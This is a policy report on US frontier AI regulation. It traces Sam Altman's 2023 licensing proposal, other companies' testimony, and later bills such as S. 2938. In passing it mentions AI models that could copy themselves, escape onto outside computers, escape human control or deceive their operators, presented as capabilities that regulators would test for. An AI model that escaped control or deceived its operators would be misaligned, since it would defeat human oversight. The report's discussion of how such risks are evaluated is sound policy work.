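# From Sam Altman's 2023 call for an AI licensing agency to company positions on later federal frontier AI bills

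## Licenses, tests and audits, and why a company might want rules for everyone

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license powerful AI models, and senators of both parties backed the idea of an agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury's account of the hearing. Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would require testing, audits, approval or licensing for every developer above some threshold. This report examines what the companies said about those bills and whether it fits with what their leaders had asked for.

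The word "regulation" is too broad to be useful here, because it covers everything from duties that cost a company almost nothing to duties that can keep its main product off the market.

### From disclosure to licensing

Disclosure is the lightest duty. A food manufacturer must print the sugar content on the packet but may sell the food however much sugar it contains. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who testified beside Altman, suggested a similar label for AI systems, covering their data, biases and limits. Anthropic (2026) asks for more in its *Advanced AI Framework*, addressed to governments in June: a published safety framework, a document describing each significantly more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months.

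Incident reporting requires a company to tell the government when something goes wrong. US federal regulations (eCFR) require an aircraft operator to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident or certain malfunctions, such as a flight control system failure. Anthropic's proposal gives AI developers 15 days to report incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

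In an independent audit, someone outside the company checks its work, as outside accountants check the annual accounts of companies listed on a stock exchange. Some AI proposals give this job to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body approved under a law to assess a developer's models and safety practices. In Anthropic's version, the evaluator reads the unredacted risk report, gets access to the developer's most capable models and publishes its own view of the risk. Anthropic concedes that developers would have an incentive to look for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the better ones at random.

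Under mandatory government testing, a public authority evaluates the models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, used periodic vehicle inspections, a familiar example of mandatory testing, to defend AI regulation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests advanced AI models. But a law can require a developer to submit a model for testing and still allow its release after a bad result.

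Under pre-release approval, nobody may release a model until the authority has cleared it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs this way, requiring companies to prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Microwave ovens instead have to meet FDA performance standards. The agency says its approach varies with the laws it enforces and the relative risks of the products.

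A revocable license is permission to operate that an authority can withdraw, like a driving license. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop one. Its argument for licensing development is that a model can be stolen or leaked before its developer deploys it. But it reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warns that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

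The order is only a rough guide to how much a proposal constrains a developer. An approval rule with a ten-day deadline may constrain a developer less than an audit with no deadline. Proposals also mix the forms. One option in Anthropic's framework starts with an independent evaluation and then lets an agency prohibit further releases if the evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe. Although this is formally an audit, it works much like an approval rule for a developer that fails.

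### Who falls under a rule, and which law wins

A rule for "advanced" developers has to define who counts as advanced. The most common test is a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists two such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set reporting duties at 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute is easy to count, and developers know the figure before training ends. But it is only a proxy for danger, and a poor one if training methods improve enough that a dangerous model can be built with less compute.

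Revenue and spending thresholds apply to the company rather than the model. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that borrows money to train one large model would probably be exempt.

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone create a novel biological agent. Altman told the senators in 2023 that he thought this would work better than a threshold based on size. But capabilities are hard to measure. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained why it had rewritten its safety policy and reported that its models had come close to capability levels it had set in advance, but its staff could not tell for certain whether the models had passed them. A company that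 struggles to apply such a threshold to its own models has reason to worry about an agency applying it.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so a federal bill can add duties and still reduce a company's overall obligations if it removes stricter state rules. In June 2026 President Trump urged Congress to supersede state AI rules, and Anthropic asked Congress not to do so without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risk, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). A company's support for a bill with a broad preemption clause is therefore weak evidence that it wants to be regulated.

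### How worked out, and how strict

Proposals in Congress usually become more specific and formal in stages. Testimony is easy to give and binds nobody. A framework sets out principles without legal text. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would have made licenses conditional on risk management and pre-deployment testing. A discussion draft is bill text that a member circulates for comment before filing it, so a complaint at that point may be a request for edits. The next stage is an introduced bill. Hawley and Blumenthal filed one in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee. Its text is in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, under *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A bill may then receive votes in committee and on the floor.

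Specificity is how far along this path a proposal has come. It is different from stringency, though the two are easy to confuse because both tend to increase as a bill takes shape. In 2023 Altman suggested, as quoted in The Washington Times (2023), that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements above a threshold of capabilities. That is about as stringent as AI proposals get, but it is hardly specific. A rule that developers must report a stolen model within 15 days is very specific but hardly stringent.

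Three years after Altman's call, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that included severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that these obligations had to be met in order, and that the most important ones depended on prerequisites the blueprint did not state.

Companies that agree on outside scrutiny can still disagree about how strict it should be. By July 2026 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all called in writing for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that they had three different institutions in mind. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from the first day. Hassabis preferred a body modeled on FINRA,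 the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman favored one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to frontier models and markets as leverage. A bill that satisfied either Amodei or Hassabis could easily be too weak or too strict for the other.

The distinction matters when interpreting a company's change of position. If a company endorses licensing in testimony and then opposes a bill that contains the same kind of licensing, the proposal has become more specific but no stricter, so the company seems to have liked the idea only while it was vague. That conclusion doesn't follow if the company endorsed testing and then opposed licensing.

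### Why shared caution is cheaper than caution alone

A universal rule binds every developer above the threshold, including foreign ones that serve the market. A company that fears its own technology ought to find such a rule easy to support. If it alone delays a model by six months for testing, it can lose customers to a rival that did not delay, but a universal rule would make the rival delay too.

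Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that when one company cuts its safety work to go faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and have reason to cut theirs. The companies end up in about the same place in the race, but with riskier systems. The paper calls this a collective action problem because all the companies would prefer joint caution, yet each expects to do better by defecting. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already made drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

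They also borrow the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn's distinction between an actor's preferences about its own behavior and its preferences about everyone else's. A company can, without contradiction, resist restraint for itself and want it for the whole industry.

Anthropic now makes the collective-action argument explicitly in its own safety policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 version dropped that approach. In the July edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company recommends safety measures for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It promises to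 follow the recommendations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, and it thinks the best route is for third parties to govern all relevant developers. A company that simply wanted to escape a burdensome promise would write the same thing, so we cannot determine Anthropic's motive from the text.

The same reasoning spread in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, without asking anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the labs wanted a neutral, government-backed arrangement to hold them all to the same rules at the same time. One OpenAI signatory,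 quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also pointed to antitrust law as a problem for private agreements.

Do companies need a government for this at all? Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. Safety research advances at its own speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a firm can go. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Starting level with each other and with safety, the two firms do at least as well pacing together as racing together when

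effective disaster rate ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth they give up by slowing down to match progress on safety. But even if both firms prefer pacing, they may not pace. Racing is the only equilibrium when the disaster rate is low, and it stops being an equilibrium when the rate is high. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria. A universal rule looks most useful in that middle range, since each firm would willingly pace if it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for longer, which is an argument for disclosure rules even among companies that want to cooperate.

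Competition does not always reduce safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single language-model provider that supplies several competing product firms. In the model, the product firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it does not capture the full value of its safety spending. Frontier developers are mostly providers, so the case for a common rule still applies to them.

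### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. Companies A and B each make 10 in profit from sales if both race or both restrain themselves. If only one restrains itself, some of its customers move to its rival, so it makes 6 and the rival makes 14. Each company also bears an expected loss from accidents, which is 6 if both race, 4 if only one does and 1 if neither does. A company's payoff is its sales profit minus this loss.

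| | B races | B restrains itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A 4, B 4 | A 10, B 2 |
| **A restrains itself** | A 2, B 10 | A 9, B 9 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 9 by holding back. Under Askell and colleagues' test, A should hold back only if 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability A assigns to B holding back. That would require *p* to be greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so A should race however much it trusts B. Both companies therefore race and get 4, although both would prefer the 9 they would get if both held back.

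Now suppose Congress requires both companies to show restraint, and the rule takes 2 from each in staff, audits and delay. Each gets 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. A company that refused to restrain itself alone should lobby for this rule.

If the rule costs 6 instead, perhaps because an understaffed agency takes months to approve each model, each company gets 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, less than the 4 it had with no rule. The break-even cost is 5, the amount by which the rule reduces each company's own accident losses. A selfish company supports the universal rule if it costs less than that and opposes it if it costs more, even though its fear of accidents is the same. Amodei made the point briefly in an August 2026 post that Kahn quotes, writing that whether regulation is good "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of."

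The rule also has to cover a company's serious competitors, and a purely domestic rule may not reach those abroad. If B is a foreign developer outside the law's reach and keeps racing, A's payoff returns to 2, minus the cost of compliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this objection to any pause in September 2026, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

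A company's support for a rule is no clearer as evidence than its opposition. Suppose a rule costs A 2 and does nothing for safety, so accident losses stay at 6. If the paperwork hurts B more and shifts 3 in sales to A, then A still comes out ahead, with 10 + 3 − 2 − 6 = 5. The payoffs also leave out harm to everyone else. If the expensive rule spared the public a loss of 50, it would be worth having even though each company ended up 1 worse off, so a company can be consistent in opposing a bill that Congress ought to pass.

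Nobody can know the compliance cost at the testimony stage, because it depends on deadlines, the agency's staffing and what counts as a new model, which are specified only in the bill text. An honest supporter of universal rules may therefore learn only then that a particular rule costs too much. To outsiders, this looks the same as losing the will to support regulation. They can tell the two apart by comparing the company's responses to several bills of different stringency. If the company also fought the rule costing 2, this arithmetic could not justify its opposition.

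## What AI company leaders asked Congress for in 2023

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act in time on social media, and he called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI." Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also testified. Senator Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

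Altman described his proposal for an AI licensing agency several times over about five weeks, in speech and in writing, and the versions differ in ways that matter for judging OpenAI's later conduct. Other companies wanted something entirely different.

### Altman's answer to Senator Kennedy

The most detailed version came when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), gives Altman's answer in three parts:

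1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." It could take the license away, and it would make sure that developers complied with safety standards.
2. The standards would focus on dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before its developer could deploy it.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards, down to its percentage score on particular questions.

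This package is demanding because it combines a revocable license with pre-release approval and an outside audit. The license got most of the attention, but the testing rule might well constrain a developer more, because a model that fails a mandatory test never reaches the market. Under the license alone, a company could keep releasing products until the agency acted against it.

Altman did not say who would run the tests, how long they could take or where the agency would find its staff. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, he said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal returned to the staffing problem and warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles" around them if they lacked money and scientific expertise.

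Altman's answer to Kennedy is better evidence of what he wanted than his more famous exchange with Senator Lindsey Graham shortly before. Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a license. Altman agreed that AI tools should need licenses and said OpenAI had been calling for this. He was "enthusiastic" about an agency and accepted that it should be able to put a company out of business. But Graham had suggested each of these ideas, and agreeing with a friendly senator's leading questions commits a witness to little. Kennedy let Altman decide what to propose, and Altman chose an agency with the power to revoke licenses, although Graham's questions may have put these ideas in his mind.

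Marcus, one of the AI industry's best-known critics, had just given Kennedy a similar answer. He wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the FDA's for drugs, and an agency that could recall products already on the market. Because Altman and one of his critics were asking for much the same thing, senators had little reason to expect much opposition. Pillsbury lists Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

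### What Altman put in writing

The written testimony is more cautious. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that the government "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. The two requirements differ greatly, because a company that registers tells the government what it is building, while a company that needs a license has to wait for permission. Congress could have required registration without licensing and still followed Altman's written suggestion.

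He was firmer about testing, writing that it was "vital" for companies working on the most powerful models to meet safety requirements. These included testing models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. He wanted a broad range of experts to develop the standards and update them regularly.

In his opening statement, transcribed by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*, Altman said "might consider," which is softer than "should," but he paired licensing with testing and no longer offered registration as an alternative.

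After the hearing, senators sent Altman further questions. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) replied on June 22 that OpenAI supported "the development of registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. This was his clearest written endorsement of licensing. He compared such licenses to those common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that license holders might have to assess a model's risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. He left open how to define the models and how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms.

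Altman called for licensing in both documents, but he asked for a new US agency only in his spoken answers. The senators liked the agency idea very much. He volunteered it to Kennedy and defended it to Graham, so it would be unfair to treat it as a slip. But a critic who accuses OpenAI of abandoning its call for an agency is relying on what its chief executive said in one morning of testimony.

Altman had promised at the hearing to send Kennedy information, and Kennedy also followed up by asking for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before release. In reply, Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of that model's risks and safeguards, and described how the company made its own decisions. A safety board gave extra review to models likely to have significantly greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones. For some risks, OpenAI set a numerical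 target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a category. For others, it judged whether its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point and whether its safeguards were sufficient.

This is a reasonable safety process for a young company, but it is not a list of tests with pass marks. Altman was asking Congress to require something that OpenAI could not yet specify for itself. He more or less acknowledged this when he wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were still actively researching standardized evaluations. Congress could have told an agency to work out the tests later, but until then OpenAI could not have known what they would cost it.

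Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published the week of the hearing, argued that Altman's licensing proposal was not "ready for prime time." It also quotes Blumenthal, who told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs" and praised his willingness to commit to specific action.

### The limits he attached

Altman proposed licensing only AI models above a threshold, and he preferred one based on capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which capabilities should count, Altman gave as examples the ability to help create novel biological agents and the ability to persuade or manipulate people.

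The persuasion example is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, a little earlier. He said licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood to mean AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. He added that this might take a long time. But Marcus had already told the senators about research in which opinionated chatbots changed their users' views, and Altman had told Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns. Taken literally, the example he gave Ossoff might have required a license for GPT-4 in 2023. Altman had asked to answer later instead of on the spot, so the inconsistency should not count heavily against him. But it shows how a few words in a definition could decide whether a law covered OpenAI's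 current product or only a future one.

If the license applied only to future models, supporting it required little of OpenAI in May 2023. Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He nevertheless declined to back the six-month pause that a widely signed open letter had demanded. According to Hendrix, he argued that audits, adversarial testing and safety standards mattered more than timing. He added that a model should have to meet those standards "before training." This was stricter than what he had told Kennedy, because it could stop a developer from building a dangerous model at all.

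Altman also wanted room for small firms and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify. Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what dangers an agency might bring. Altman's first worry was that it would slow American industry enough for China or somebody else to make faster progress. He also worried about rules that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. He said the pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He did not propose fully exempting everyone else, since a smaller model can also cause great harm, but he never said which rules smaller developers would have to follow. Marcus agreed and added that an agency might do little except keep small competitors out.

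Altman told Durbin that the United States should lead "and do things first," but that rules would need global reach to be effective. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, as a precedent. He thought the supply chain for advanced chips gave the United States the leverage to set standards that other countries would have to work with. When Graham raised China, Altman replied that the controls needed "global effect" but did not have to come from a world organization.

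In May 2023, Altman supported an American license without making it conditional on an international agreement. He treated foreign competition as a reason to design the rules carefully and extend them abroad. If OpenAI later argued that China's progress ruled out an American license, that would be a change from his earlier position.

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever outlined international oversight in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would probably need something like the IAEA to oversee systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI." Above a threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could first adopt some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries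 could then put them into law.

They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year. That would go well beyond licensing, because even a developer that passed every test would have to slow down. But they presented the limit as one of several possibilities, in a post that offered only "initial thinking."

Below the threshold, they wanted companies and open-source projects to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits." They wrote that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. That exemption fits what Altman had told Hirono about licensing, but it fits less well with his reply when Blumenthal proposed that independent labs publish scorecards on the accuracy of AI models. Altman called that "a great idea" and said independent audits were very important, referring to products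 people were already using. Perhaps he favored voluntary audits of current models and wanted to make them compulsory only for later ones, but he didn't make this clear at the hearing.

### IBM wanted to regulate uses

IBM disagreed with OpenAI about what the law should regulate. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) asked for "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. She wrote that a worker can use the same wrench on a desk or an airplane, and that the rules for each product depend mainly on how people will use it. She called it "a serious error" to regulate generative AI apart from its applications.

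IBM's plan still included legal duties. The government would define which uses were high-risk, such as decisions about credit, housing or employment. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess the likely impact on the public and test for bias, usually doing the checks themselves, and attest that they had done so.

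The two plans would cover different systems. If a bank used a small, cheap model to decide who gets a mortgage, IBM's rules would apply but Altman's license requirement would not, because the model is nowhere near the frontier. Altman's tests would cover a newly trained, unreleased model that can copy itself onto other computers, while IBM's rules would not apply until someone put that model to a high-risk use. Hirono raised a related difficulty. She told Montgomery that the same general-purpose tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud, so she did not see how a law based on uses could separate the two.

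Montgomery's answers about an agency shifted over the morning. When Graham asked whether there should be one to regulate the technology, she said "I don't think so." Asked whether companies should need a license to produce such tools, she said "potentially, yes" for some of them. She told Senator Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that existing regulators could act in their own fields and that she did not want to delay them, but she agreed when he objected that they lacked resources and legal powers. When Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked if she could imagine the need for a nimble agency that monitored AI, she said "Oh, absolutely." He pressed for a clearer answer, and she encouraged Congress to make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology, then said yes again.

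Her later written answers suggest that she had given way to the senators' pressure and that IBM's position had not changed. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) wrote on June 5 that existing agencies with technical expertise should enforce the rules, but she suggested a mechanism for finding harms that those agencies could not address. She also asked for federal preemption of state laws on similar concerns and did not want private citizens to be able to sue under the new rules.

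FedScoop reported that IBM opposed a new federal agency focused on AI, and quoted its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, arguing that governments must regulate use cases and leave the underlying computer science alone. An IBM statement carried by IT-Online was blunter about licenses than Montgomery had been with Graham: "We should not create a licensing regime for AI." IBM argued that licensing would raise costs, hold back open-source developers and entrench a few powerful companies.

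IBM and OpenAI also disagreed about liability. Altman had told Durbin at the hearing that a new technology needed a new framework for deciding who pays when it causes harm. In his June answers, he proposed dividing responsibility among the AI developer, the companies that build products on its models, and the users, according to what each could control. Montgomery thought courts could handle most cases under existing common law. Hawley preferred lawsuits to an agency. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they are supposed to oversee, and he proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by AI. Altman thought that people might already be able to sue, but agreed that clearer consumer protection laws would be good.

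### Microsoft's and Nvidia's testimony in September

By September, Blumenthal and Hawley had circulated their licensing framework, which also called for an independent oversight body. They discussed it at a hearing on September 12, the subcommittee's third on AI, and Blumenthal said he hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, called the framework "a very strong and positive step in the right direction." He asked Congress to require licenses "for advanced AI models and uses in high-risk scenarios" and to create an independent agency with real and effective oversight. He also wanted a way to cut off any AI system controlling critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, much as a circuit breaker cuts power to a house.

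Smith's endorsement is stronger evidence than Altman's in one respect, because Smith accepted the most demanding elements of a framework that two senators had written, while Altman was describing his own plan, which he could adjust to suit OpenAI. Smith also went further than Altman on scope, because he supported licensing high-risk uses of AI, which already existed in 2023 and could have been licensed without waiting for AGI. His main suggestion for improving the framework was that it might do more to promote the benefits of AI.

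Even so, Smith said that the framework, "by design," did not try to answer every question, so he could support licensing without accepting any particular threshold, deadline or penalty. Microsoft and OpenAI also shared commercial interests, which makes their support for licensing weaker evidence of an industry consensus than support from two unconnected rivals would have been. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January, although Altman told the Senate that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control the company.

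William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified at the same hearing and was much less supportive of licensing. He said existing law already covered many AI applications. Services in high-risk sectors "could be subject to" stricter licensing and certification when necessary, he said, and less risky applications might need less. He dismissed as science fiction the fear that frontier models would turn into an uncontrollable general intelligence. Altman's main argument to Hirono for a license had depended on that risk.

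Dally and Altman also disagreed about whether an American rule could govern AI development abroad. Altman had expected the chip supply chain to give the United States leverage. Dally told the senators that no nation or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, and that other countries would build AI systems with or without American components. Nvidia sells AI chips and would lose business if the government used them as leverage, so Dally, its chief scientist, was not a neutral witness. But if he was right, a US licensing requirement would not constrain some foreign competitors.

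The table lists the positions these four companies took in 2023, along with IBM's separate statement on licensing. It omits Google and Anthropic, which had no witness at the May or September hearing.

| Company | License | Tests or audits | New US agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed, for future models above a capability threshold | Endorsed both: tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits | Endorsed, in spoken answers only |
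| Microsoft | Endorsed, for advanced models and high-risk uses | Endorsed safety controls, including a cutoff for AI that runs critical infrastructure | Endorsed |
| IBM | "Potentially" for some tools, in testimony; rejected outright in a company statement | Endorsed impact assessments and bias tests, for high-risk uses only | Opposed, apart from a qualified yes to Booker |
| Nvidia | Open to it in high-risk sectors, when necessary | Open to certification in high-risk sectors, when necessary | No position in its opening statement |

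## What the later federal bills would require of developers

The framework that Microsoft endorsed in September 2023 would have required frontier developers to get a license. Most federal proposals since then rely instead on testing, outside audits or a power to stop a dangerous model, and none of them had become law by early December 2026.

### Three proposals from 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework on September 8, 2023, as a short list of principles. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body and get a license to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. As a condition of the license, companies would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The framework would also have let the oversight body audit applicants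 and let people harmed by AI sue.

GPT-4 was already on sale, and Altman had told the senators that he wanted licenses only for later models, so on this point the framework went further than his proposal. But it had no compute threshold, fines or deadline for deciding applications, and it did not propose preemption. The two senators' bill, introduced two years later, has legal text and fines but does not require a license.

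In November 2023, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which would instead have regulated AI mainly by its use, as IBM had wanted. Organizations that used AI for critical purposes, such as running infrastructure, would have had to assess the risks and certify their own compliance with Commerce Department testing standards. A frontier model that wasn't used for such purposes would not have needed certification, however capable it was. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it expired with that Congress in January 2025.

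Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, came closest to Altman's plan. In April 2024 he and a small bipartisan group of senators outlined rules for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer would have needed a license to release such a model, and would have had to show safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats to get one. The license would also have determined how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model might have qualified for open-source release, while a riskier one might have gone only to vetted customers.

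In December 2024 the group introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney left the Senate, so no frontier developer had to decide whether to oppose it.

### S. 2938 and the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. The text in AGORA covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It has no exemption for small, foreign or open-source developers. A start-up that substantially modified someone else's open-weight model of that size would have the same duties as the company that trained it. The Secretary of Energy could propose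 a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

The bill would work like this:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department sets up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.
2. Every covered developer must participate. On request, it must hand over whatever the program needs, which may include the system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its architecture and training.
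3. The program offers standardized and classified tests of how likely the system is to escape human control, deceive its operators or become a weapon for an adversary, among other dangers. Its testers must attack the system's safeguards at least as hard as real-world attackers probably would. The developer gets a formal report on the results.
4. Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting the duties in step 2. Deployment includes selling access and releasing a system as open source.
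5. Anyone who breaks these rules pays at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum.
6. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary recommends a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements and perhaps a new agency. The Secretary updates the plan every year. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

A developer satisfies step 4 by cooperating with the tests, whatever they find, so the step falls short of pre-release approval. The bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no express power to reject a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that AI could cause human extinction, also treats the bill mainly as a disclosure rule. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill for giving the government essentially all the information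 about a system before the public can use it.

The rule's effect on release dates is harder to predict because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not define "participate." If the department counted an unfinished evaluation as incomplete participation, it could delay a release for months without formally rejecting the model. Otherwise, a developer could release the model the day after handing over the weights.

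Handing over a model's weights might worry developers more than the tests. A frontier model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and a second copy would give thieves another place to steal them from. A violation lasting a year would also bring fines of at least $365 million, which would ruin most start-ups but not the largest technology companies.

MIRI criticizes the bill as too narrow. A developer would have no obligations to the program before it starts training a model, and it could use the finished model internally without disclosing it. (The definition of a developer includes someone who has started a training run, so the department could perhaps request information earlier.) MIRI also wanted the permanent plan to address superintelligence developed outside the United States. The bill can cover a foreign company that offers a model to Americans, but not one that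 develops a dangerous model and keeps it in its own country.

S. 2938 has no preemption clause, so a developer would have to comply with both it and any state laws. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the bill's sponsors were still asking for a vote almost a year after introducing it. They wrote to congressional leaders, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

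### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The draft covers schools, jobs and cybersecurity as well as frontier AI. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Frontier developers would also have to publish a report on each new model by the day they deploy it, and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would make CAISI permanent and authorize $100 million a year for it through 2029.

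The draft's main new idea was to make each large developer hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by CAISI. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the IVO would check every six months whether the developer was following the rules and had adequate safeguards. The draft also offered government testing, but only as a voluntary program.

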